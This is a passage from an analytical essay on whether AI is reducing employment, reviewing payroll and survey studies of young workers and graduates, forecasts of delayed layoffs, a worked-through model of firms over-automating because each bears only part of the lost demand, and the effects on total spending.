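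Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable shortfall. The shortfall among young workers came from firms hiring fewer of them, and the researchers found no sign that firms were pushing young workers out. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic, Claude's developer, publishes data on whether users in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to the AI or work on them with it. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users hand over more tasks. It was about 10% lower for each standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, in this kind of use. Collaborative use showed no such pattern, and among workers over 40 it went with slightly higher employment.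 It is hard to see why high interest rates would hurt young people only in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over to Claude.

Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts and not as estimates of what AI caused.

### Interest rates, the hiring boom and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and the pandemic hiring boom in technology was ending around the same time. Researchers who compare employment before and after November 2022 could easily mistake either change for an effect of AI.

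To account for interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their comparison using estimates of how sensitive each occupation is to rate changes. The adjustment barely changed the fall in young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation than it looks, because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries. The 2022 rate rise may have affected office work differently. The timing is more persuasive, since the gap continued to widen until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

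To test whether firms were only undoing the hiring boom, the researchers left out computer occupations and then technology firms, and neither changed the result much. They also traced the gap back to 2018. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen roughly 17 points further. If firms had only been undoing the boom, the decline should have stopped when relative employment returned to its old level.

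Other studies find that hiring weakened before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT came out. An analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, described by Nemecek, found that 2021 and 2022 graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) says that, after adjustment, some of that decline may have begun earlier.

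AI can hardly explain a fall in hiring in 2022, when the models could do very little. But SIEPR notes that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among entry-level workers did not become notable until 2024. By then the models were much better and more firms were using them. Most plausibly, interest rates and over-hiring started the decline and AI has contributed to it since.

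Education is harder to account for than either of these. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it shrank from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Young graduates may have had other troubles, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and AI may have little to do with the gap. Or AI may be particularly good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

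A general hiring slump can also look like a problem specific to the young. In a paper published by the think tank EIG (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers stop hiring for a year and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter while every other age group stays the same size. If firms in exposed occupations cut hiring at all ages, payroll data would show a sharp fall in employment among the young.

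This is a good objection to the idea that AI replaces juniors in particular, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in how much they rely on new entrants.

Finally, ADP's clients are not typical of the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights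 the survey. The decline in hiring therefore looks real in the office industries where AI is most useful, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to young workers in general.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI has made it harder to start a career, the effect should be clearest among people leaving college in 2026, when AI tools were more capable than in any earlier year. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate.

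Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the researchers compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not searched in the previous four weeks raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

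The two comparison groups help account for the effects of interest rates and the general hiring slump, because everyone in them was looking for work in the same economy. They help less if a slump hits new graduates harder than others, though that would have raised unemployment among graduates, and it did not rise. A more serious problem is that Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years. If AI was already reducing graduate hiring in 2024 and 2025, those years are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. "No significant increase" also means only that any increase was too small to distinguish from chance in household surveys, which include few people of this age in any one occupation.

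*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped graduates by college major and found worse outcomes. Among those whose majors were most exposed to AI, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Both studies can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's data but earns and spends less than a programmer would.

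### The economy as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the labour market more broadly and has repeatedly found very little effect from AI. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The lab also uses a dissimilarity index to track how fast the mix of occupations is changing. The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a town's 100 workers go from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 45 clerks and 55 nurses, the index is 5%.

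Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, which describes the study's 2025 edition, reports that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was in wide use. Comparing with earlier periods guards against blaming AI for older trends. But the index cannot detect a firm that hires fewer people in every occupation, since the mix would stay the same.

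Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a much larger estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers extended the growth trend in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 and found 1.5 million fewer jobs today than it predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike the measured fall of 700,000, the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

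### Firms that adopted AI

All these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. SIEPR's brief also cites research that looks directly at firms using AI. It covers clients of Ramp, an expense-management company that can see which clients pay for AI. Employment at clients that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, and the firms that spent the most on AI per employee accounted for the growth.

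This would be surprising if AI mainly replaced workers. But Ramp's clients are not representative, since many are technology firms, and a fast-growing firm may buy software and hire people for the same reason. Comparing adopters with other firms in the same months controls for interest rates, which all of them face, but not for differences in how fast the firms were already growing. Adopters may also take customers from competitors, who then cut jobs, so employment could rise at every firm that uses AI and still fall in the industry as a whole.

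Broader surveys suggest that AI has not affected employment at most firms. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in Census Bureau data noticed any effect of AI on employment, and that gains were as common as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study matched data on workers' use of AI to their firms and found that tasks had changed but employment, hours and earnings had not.

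### Why the results differ

| Study | People or firms studied | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaymak | Workers by occupation | Overlap between tasks and AI capabilities | Unemployment rose more in exposed occupations |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | Unemployed people | Overlap between tasks and AI patents | Steady workers in exposed occupations explain at most a third of slower job finding |
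| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP clients' workers aged 22–25 | Tasks a language model could do or speed up | Employment 19% below less exposed peers |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | None in the main comparison | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates | Exposure of college major | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
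| SIEPR | Firms that adopted AI | Spending on AI | Employment up 10% in two years |

Age explains much of the conflict between the Stanford payroll study and the Yale analysis. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If employment among these exposed young workers is 19% lower than it would otherwise be, total employment is only about 1% lower. An economy-wide test could easily miss a drop that small.

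Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms over-hired, how easily people can work from home, and how much they depend on tariffs or immigrant workers. Each measure selects a somewhat different set of occupations, so these other influences affect its results to a different degree. The Stanford team's results for young workers held up under five alternative measures, but SIEPR's comparison of unemployment across all ages did not show the gap that Kaymak found.

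Results also depend on the starting date. Late 2022 was close to the peak of the job market, so nearly any group looks worse off by comparison. The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR. That rise is large, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to other groups, which suggests that much of it came from a weaker job market for everyone. St. Louis Fed research, as described by the trade publication CIO Dive, supports this explanation. The research attributes the fall in employment among 18- to 24-year-olds mainly to a decline in job openings, which hurts first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs.

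The evidence supports a modest version of premise 1 of the case for restraint. Firms in some industries are probably hiring fewer young people because of AI, but AI has not yet caused large job losses across the economy.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast of delayed layoffs

Economists at Goldman Sachs expect this to change. In their outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg describes, they predict another year of low hiring and few layoffs "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years". One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition.

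They expect a delay mainly because the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A healthy firm may put off reorganising its work even when it has the technology. When sales fall, it has to cut costs, and once business improves it may find it can manage without the people it let go.

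One objection is that AI changes jobs more than it eliminates them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich in which the meat (the core task) is shrinking and the bun (supervising the AI and checking its output) is growing. This shift would protect many jobs as long as AI needs a lot of checking, but fewer if the systems become reliable enough that one person can check the work of ten.

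The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as wanting someone to share the blame or not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. He may be right about ordinary times, but a manager whose company is losing money is less free to act on such motives. His argument could explain why routine jobs disappeared mostly in recessions.

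The forecast is also hard to test soon. Goldman's economists had already said in October 2025 that the full effects might not appear until a recession, and they do not expect one in 2027, so another quiet year would not be evidence against their forecast. A downturn would be a better test. If they are right, firms would then cut more jobs in exposed occupations than in others with a similar drop in sales, and would not restore those jobs in the recovery.

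## Why each firm can gain while all firms lose

Large layoffs from AI would not alone justify restraining firms. The case for restraint also needs premise 3, that each firm ignores costs its decisions impose on others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas support this premise with a theoretical model. In it, every firm can see that layoffs will shrink the market they all sell to, but each still automates more than is good for firms as a group. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages don't describe any real industry.

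### How the model works

N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and one worker does each task at first. Then AI becomes available, and all the firms decide at the same moment what share of their tasks to automate. This share is α, and each automated task displaces one worker. The other quantities are:

- **w** is the wage for a task and **c** is the cost of having AI do it, so the firm saves **s = w − c** on each task it automates.
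- **λ** is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product.
- **η** is the income replacement rate, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover.
- **ℓ = λ(1 − η)w** is the demand lost per automated task. A displaced worker is (1 − η)w poorer and would have spent a share λ of that money on the industry's product.
- **k** measures the cost of integrating AI into the firm's work. Firms start with the easiest tasks, so a firm that has already automated a share α pays kα to integrate the next one.

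The firms' owners spend nothing on the product, and customers outside the industry spend a fixed amount. All N firms produce the same quantity and charge the same price, so each receives 1/N of whatever customers spend.

Now consider a firm deciding whether to automate one more task. It saves s on labour and pays kα for integration. The displaced worker spends ℓ less on the industry's product, but N firms share this loss, so the firm itself loses only ℓ/N. Its profit therefore changes by

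s − ℓ/N − kα

The integration cost rises as the firm automates more, and the firm stops when this sum reaches zero. Each firm therefore chooses

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms instead decided together, aiming for the largest total profit, they would count the whole demand loss ℓ and not just one firm's share of it. The jointly best rate is

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting one from the other gives the over-automation gap:

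ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

These formulas apply when both rates are between 0% and 100%. "Jointly best" here means best for the owners. If displaced workers recover less than their full pay, every automated task lowers workers' total income, so workers as a group would prefer no automation.

### An example with seven firms

Suppose there are seven firms with 100 tasks each, and money is measured in units of one worker's annual pay (w = 1). AI does a task for 0.3, workers spend half their income on the industry's product (λ = 0.5), displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay (η = 0.3), and k = 1. Each automated task then saves the firm 0.70 and reduces spending on the industry's product by 0.35, of which the firm itself loses 0.05.

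Each firm automates (0.70 − 0.05)/1, or 65%, of its tasks. The best rate for all firms together is (0.70 − 0.35)/1, or 35%. The gap is 30 percentage points.

When a firm automates the task that brings it to 50%, it saves 0.70, pays 0.50 for integration and loses 0.05 in sales, for a net gain of 0.15. But the other six firms lose 0.05 each, or 0.30 in total, so the seven firms together are 0.15 worse off.

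The table shows the results for each firm if all seven automate the same share and customers outside the industry spend 1,000 in total. Workers' income includes what displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits.

| Share automated | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| 35% | 180.6 | 81.6 | 99.0 | 75.5 |
| 65% | 170.1 | 75.6 | 94.5 | 54.5 |

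At 65% automation, each firm still earns 1.6 more than it did with no automation. The firms are worse off only compared with 35%, where each would have earned 6.1 more than with no automation. They have competed away almost three-quarters of what AI could have added to their profits. A press release about the paper, Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (2026), says that workers and owners both end up worse off, and it too is comparing the outcome with collective restraint, not with a world without AI. Workers' income is 28% lower at 65% than at 35%, while profits are only about 5% lower.

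The lost profit grows with the square of the gap, so if the firms closed half the gap by automating 50% of their tasks, each would recover three-quarters of the 4.5 it gave up.

### When firms earn less than before

The 1.6 that firms have left would disappear if AI cost 0.36 per task instead of 0.30. Each firm would then automate 59% of its tasks and earn slightly less than if AI had never been available.

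The starkest case arises when integration costs nothing (k = 0). Every task then brings a firm the same gain or loss, so the firm automates all of its tasks or none. Suppose AI costs 0.6 per task and workers spend 90% of their income on the industry's product, with the other numbers as before. Automating a task saves the firm 0.40 but removes 0.63 of demand from the industry. That loss is spread evenly across the seven firms, so the firm that automates loses only 0.09 of demand. The table shows how one firm's profit changes from the starting point, depending on what it and the other six do.

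| | Other six keep their workers | Other six automate everything |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −54 |
| Firm automates everything | +31 | −23 |

Each firm is 31 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. All seven therefore automate, and each ends up 23 worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off.

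This case requires fairly expensive AI. With the spending habits of the earlier example, ℓ is 0.35, so the saving is smaller than the lost demand only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI costs almost nothing, s is close to the full wage, which ℓ cannot exceed. For example, a firm that replaces a worker earning $50,000 with a $5,000 AI service saves $45,000. If workers spend 90% of their income on the industry's product and recover 30% of their lost pay, the lost demand is $31,500. So as AI gets cheaper, owners become less likely to lose by automating everything.

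Easier integration also widens the gap only up to a point. In the seven-firm example, lowering k from 1 to 0.65 widens it from 30 to 46 points, because firms then automate everything while the jointly best rate is 54%. As k falls further, the jointly best rate keeps rising until it reaches 100% at k = 0.35. At or below that value there is no gap, because full automation gives the owners their highest joint profit. Workers' income is then at its lowest, but a complaint on their behalf would have to rest on fairness, since the firms would no longer be harming one another by automating too much.

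### Why more competitors widen the gap

In this model, competition makes the problem worse, although economists usually expect it to benefit the public. The more firms there are, the smaller the share of the lost sales each one bears. Tsoukalas said in Boston University's release, "Every firm feels a tiny pinch". The table uses the first example's numbers and changes only the number of firms.

| Number of firms | Share each automates | Gap (points) | Profit gained per firm |
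|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 69.3% | 34.3 | 0.2 |
| Very many | 70% | 35 | 0 |

A monopolist bears the whole demand loss and chooses the jointly best automation rate. With two firms, the gap between the rate they choose and the jointly best rate is half its maximum, and with seven firms it is 86%. Breaking up an industry of 50 firms into 500 would therefore barely change the gap, but merging an industry's only two firms would eliminate it.

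Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the problem should be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, rather than at dominant technology companies. That conclusion depends on treating one industry as the whole market. In the model, N is both the number of competing firms and the number of firms that share the loss when dismissed workers spend less. In a real economy these numbers can be very different. A software company with no competitors would still lose almost no sales by dismissing its programmers, because they spend their pay on rent, food and cars. It would have about as little reason to hold back as a firm with thousands of competitors.

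### Why foresight and agreements fail

Every firm in the model knows exactly how much demand each layoff removes, but it automates anyway because the formula for its best automation rate doesn't include the other firms' rates. If the others automate heavily, a firm loses sales whether or not it keeps its own workers. Automating 65% of its tasks is therefore each firm's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever it expects the others to do.

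This makes the problem harder to solve than a failure to coordinate. In "big push" models of economic development, an investment is profitable only if other firms invest too, so once firms agree to invest together, none has a reason to back out. In the automation model, a firm can gain by breaking the agreement. If all seven firms promise to stop at 35% and one secretly goes to 65%, its profit rises by 4.5, while each of the others loses 1.5.

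A smaller group of M firms could still set its automation rate jointly. It would count its members' share of the demand loss and automate (s − Mℓ/N)/k. If four of the seven firms form such a group, they automate 50% while the other three stay at 65%. Each member then gains 2.8 relative to no automation, compared with 1.6 if nobody cooperated, but each outsider gains 4.6. A member that left the group would gain 3.1 even after the remaining three adjusted their plans, so it would leave. With these numbers, no group of more than three firms would hold together.

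All of this assumes that firms decide only once. Real firms compete for years, and companies that meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain an agreement by threatening to retaliate against anyone who breaks it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here. They argue that automation is expensive and hard to undo, so retaliation comes too late, and that a firm cannot easily observe how much its competitors have automated. The argument about cost fits a robotic warehouse better than an AI service that a firm can cancel at the end of the month, although rehiring experienced staff takes longer. The difficulty of observing competitors is more serious, since even governments have learned little about which layoffs AI caused. Competition authorities might also scrutinize an agreement among competitors to limit automation.

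Bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't solve the problem either. If workers negotiate severance pay for each automated task, the firm saves less and the displaced workers have more to spend, so the gap narrows. It closes only if the severance replaces all the lost pay. In the seven-firm example, that is 0.70 per task, exactly what the firm saves, so the firm would automate nothing. The workers also have no reason to negotiate over the rest of the harm, because it falls on the owners of other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes those other firms.

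### When displaced workers earn more

Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on η. If displaced workers recover exactly what they lost, demand does not change and the gap is zero. If they move into better-paid jobs, η is greater than 1 and ℓ becomes negative, so each automated task adds to demand. The firm that automates receives only 1/N of the extra sales and therefore has too little reason to automate.

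| η | Share each firm automates | Jointly best share | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 20% | 43 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 60% | 9 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 71% | 80% | −9 |

The firms' choices hardly change from one row to the next, because each firm notices only a seventh of the effect on demand, but the jointly best rate goes from 20% to 80%. An observer therefore could not tell from the firms' behaviour whether they were automating too much or too little, and would have to find out what happened to the displaced workers. Anything that raises η, such as faster rehiring, reduces the problem without changing the firms' decisions much.

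According to Boston University's release, the two researchers expect η to stay below 1 with AI, even though earlier technologies eventually led to better jobs, because AI may learn to do newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. This is a plausible guess, but the model cannot support it because it takes η as given. The paper also mentions that building data centres and energy infrastructure could raise η by creating skilled jobs that pay more than the ones AI replaces.

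### Better AI, falling wages and new firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test whether ordinary market forces would close the gap, starting with improvements in AI. AI can improve in two ways, and the first is by getting cheaper. This raises the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly by the same amount. If the cost per task is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the seven firms automate 85% of tasks, when 55% would be best for them. The gap is still 30 percentage points, but each firm now earns 10.6 more than with no automation, so cheaper AI has left the owners much better off.

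If AI instead produces more output per task than a person does, firms have another reason to automate, because a firm that produces more than its competitors takes a larger share of total sales. But all the firms expand for this reason, so none gains market share. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In the seven-firm example, AI that produces 10% more per task raises the share of tasks each firm automates from 65% to about 78%, while the share that is best for the firms jointly stays at 35%. Each firm then earns about 3 less than with no automation, even though the industry makes 8% more of its product.

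Falling wages somewhat restrain automation. As firms displace workers, more people compete for the remaining jobs and wages drop, which makes workers cheaper to keep. In the paper's numerical illustration, the wage falls by half a percent for every percentage point of automation. Firms then automate 44% of tasks and the jointly best rate is 26%, a gap of 18 points compared with 30 when wages are fixed. But the wage is 22% lower for everyone, including the people who kept their jobs. More people have work than with fixed wages, when firms automated 65% of tasks, but the lower wage leaves workers' total income almost the same, at 54 per firm.

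The entry of new firms does not remove the gap either, because each firm still bears only its own share of the lost demand. Entry does produce one odd result when integration costs nothing. Suppose workers spend all their income on the product and AI costs 0.80 per task, so automating a task saves 0.20 and reduces demand by 0.70. With three firms, each would bear 0.23 of that loss, more than it saves, so none automates. If customers outside the industry spend 1,000, each firm earns 333.

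A fourth firm is considering entry, which costs 220. It would earn 250 if nobody automated, so entry would be profitable. But with four firms, each bears only 0.175 of the lost demand per task. This is less than the saving, so all four would automate. Each firm's profit would then fall to 200, less than the cost of entry, so the fourth firm stays out. The possibility of automation has protected the other three from competition, even though no one has lost a job to AI.

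Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tried many combinations of parameter values in a more general version of the model that includes integration costs. In over 94% of the combinations that met their conditions, enough firms entered for over-automation to occur. They did not check how common such combinations are in real industries.

### Where the money goes

The baseline model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's product. If owners spend 30% of their profits on it, each of the seven firms automates 63% of its tasks instead of 65%, and the jointly best rate does not change. The effect is small because the last tasks a firm automates add hardly any profit. At 65%, a firm saves 0.70 on the next task but pays 0.65 to integrate it, which leaves the owner very little extra to spend.

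The model also leaves out spending by the people whom firms pay for AI and integration, and this omission matters much more. At 65%, each firm pays 19.5 for AI services and 21.1 for integration, about 41 in total, while workers have lost 45.5. AI companies, software engineers and consultants therefore receive almost as much as workers have lost, but the model treats all of that money as if it vanished.

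Suppose these suppliers spend a quarter of what they receive on the industry's product, half the share that workers spend. Each firm then automates 69% of its tasks and the jointly best rate rises to 57%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 12. If the suppliers spend the same share as workers, the jointly best rate is 100% and firms automate too little. A quarter may be too high, since much of the money for AI goes to a few large companies that may save it or spend it abroad. But the size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on the share that suppliers spend on the product, which the model sets to zero.

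Adding more industries to the model could make the problem larger or smaller. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the one-industry model understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. Laid-off workers do spend less in other industries, but the model also leaves out what owners and suppliers spend there.

The assumption that all firms are the same matters less. If firms differ in size, a firm with 40% of the market bears 40% of the demand loss and automates 56% of its tasks, while one with 10% of the market automates 66.5%. Both automation rates are above 35%. The paper also argues, without a formal proof, that the gap would persist if firms competed more aggressively on price or if some tasks were hard to separate from others, though it would be smaller in some of these cases.

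### Looking for the effect in data

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many workers. In most models of competition, a technology that cuts costs raises profits, so falling profits would be hard to explain without lost demand. They name customer support, software services and the back offices of banks as places to start, but acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for such a test.

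The test could also miss the problem. In the seven-firm example, which uses the paper's illustrative numbers, firms automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them and still earn more than before automating. A researcher who compared profits before and after automation would find an increase and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Profits do fall as automation rises from 35% to 65%, but the researcher would need figures from the years in between to notice. Even then, profits could have fallen simply because competition forced firms to pass their savings on to customers.

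### Counting money or counting goods

A deeper objection is that the firms' losses reflect a shift of goods from workers to other customers, not a drop in the total. In the basic model the industry always produces the same quantity, and when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything is sold. In the seven-firm example the price is 12% lower at 65% automation than at zero. Workers can buy 38% less of the product, while customers outside the industry, who spend the same amount as before, get 13% more.

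The economist Albrecht raises this kind of objection to the Citrini scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He points out that prices adjust in a market, and that revenue one person loses is a cost someone else saves. He is criticizing a story about the whole economy, not this model, but the point applies here too. The demand externality resembles the loss the bakery causes its rival by taking customers, because buyers gain what the sellers lose.

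Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas grant part of this when they discuss more productive AI, writing that their measure of welfare is in money and so understates the gain from lower prices. But the measure also leaves out customers outside the industry, which affects the basic model too. With the seven-firm numbers, a planner who gave equal weight to workers' income and owners' profits would forbid all automation, even though AI does the same work for 30% of the wage. Total profit is also a questionable standard, because sellers can often raise it by agreeing to keep prices high, and few people would call that efficient.

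The lost sales could still lead to a loss of goods in two ways. First, displaced workers may find nothing useful to do, so society pays for the AI and gets no other work from the people it replaced. This waste would occur even if the firm were a monopolist, so it is not the externality in this model. Second, prices may fall too slowly. If firms cannot or will not cut prices when customers have less money, they sell less, produce less and need fewer workers, who then also spend less. This cannot happen in the basic model, where the price always falls far enough to sell everything.

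## Whether total spending falls

Because prices and wages adjust slowly, a lasting fall in total spending can reduce output and employment. Layoffs would cause such a fall only if displaced workers lost income for a long time, the people who gained income spent less of it than the workers would have, and governments and central banks failed to make up the difference. The evidence is strong for the first condition and weaker for the second. The third depends largely on choices that policymakers have yet to make.

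### What displaced workers lose

The best-known estimate of what workers lose comes from a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used Pennsylvania earnings records to follow people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left when it was making large job cuts. Six years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

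Later studies found that the loss depends heavily on when and where people lose their jobs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated that American men caught in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) found losses three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of the southern European workers found another job. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation often required skills the worker lacked, so the worker moved to an occupation that paid less.

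A 25% loss means an income replacement rate of 75%, before any benefits. In the earlier example, a firm replaces a worker on $50,000 with an AI service costing $15,000. At that rate, the worker loses $12,500 a year and spends $11,250 less, while the firm's owners spend $10,500 more. Other businesses lose only $750 a year, so a small change in what the owners spend would reverse the result.

These estimates may overstate how much people are now losing in earnings because of AI. They describe long-serving employees, whereas AI has so far probably affected mostly young people whom firms did not hire and who had no seniority to lose. Jacobson and colleagues also compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs throughout, although some of the displaced workers would have lost theirs later anyway. The young people's losses may be closer to the 13% fall in earnings that the Census Bureau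 found among graduates with the most exposed majors.

### What owners do with the gain

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) found in *Do the Rich Save More?* that people with higher lifetime incomes save a much larger share of their income, but that the difference is smaller for each additional dollar. Only the additional income matters here, because the owners already had the rest of their income before the firm automated.

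Owners also spend more of a dividend than of a rise in their share price. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) found that when Swedish households' shares rose in value, the poorer half spent about 23% of the unrealised gain and the wealthiest 30% spent about 3%. All groups spent more of the money when it came as dividends. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a standard estimate of two cents of spending for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

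Even two cents per dollar can matter, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit. If investors value the firm at 20 times its annual profit, the $35,000 it saves each year adds $700,000 to its value. Shareholders who spend two percent of that gain each year spend an extra $14,000, more than the $11,250 that the displaced worker stops spending. This assumes that the firm keeps its saving. If it lowered prices instead, total spending would probably be higher still.

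Firms can also invest their profits, which creates demand just as household shopping does. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) put AI investment in February at $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP. The Economic Policy Institute found a smaller contribution to growth in earlier data. The kinds of investment that AI should increase added about 0.76 percentage points in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. Perhaps a third or more of the equipment was imported, so part of this spending supported jobs abroad.

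This support could end suddenly. Construction of data centres will slow once firms have enough of them, and share prices may fall. The Economic Policy Institute calculated that a fall in share prices of about a quarter would reduce American consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP.

It is also unclear how much income has shifted from workers to owners. The think tank reports that the profit share of income at non-financial companies rose by about five percentage points between 2019 and 2023, but that workers regained two of those points in 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute, quoted in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), see labour income falling steadily as a share of GDP. The two claims use different measures, and neither isolates the effect of AI.

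### How automation could cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model what happens if such a shift occurs. In their model, machines do some tasks and workers do the rest. The machines' owners receive a share of income equal to the machines' share of tasks. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners value wealth for its own sake and save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so the economy can produce less than it could and leave people unemployed.

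The numbers below use Fornaro and Wolf's illustrative values. Machines do 40% of tasks at first, and output is 100. Workers earn and spend 60. Owners spend the other 40, about 29 on replacing worn-out machinery and 11 on their own consumption. Then AI raises the machines' share of tasks to 43%. Suppose investment stays the same and the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged.

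1. Firms could now produce more than 100. But out of every 100 they sell, workers receive 57 instead of 60.
2. Owners receive 43 but still spend only slightly more than 40, so customers would buy only about 97 of the 100.
3. Firms cut production and jobs because they cannot sell everything. Workers then earn less and spend less, which reduces sales again.
4. Output stops falling at 93. Workers earn and spend 53, and owners earn and spend 40.

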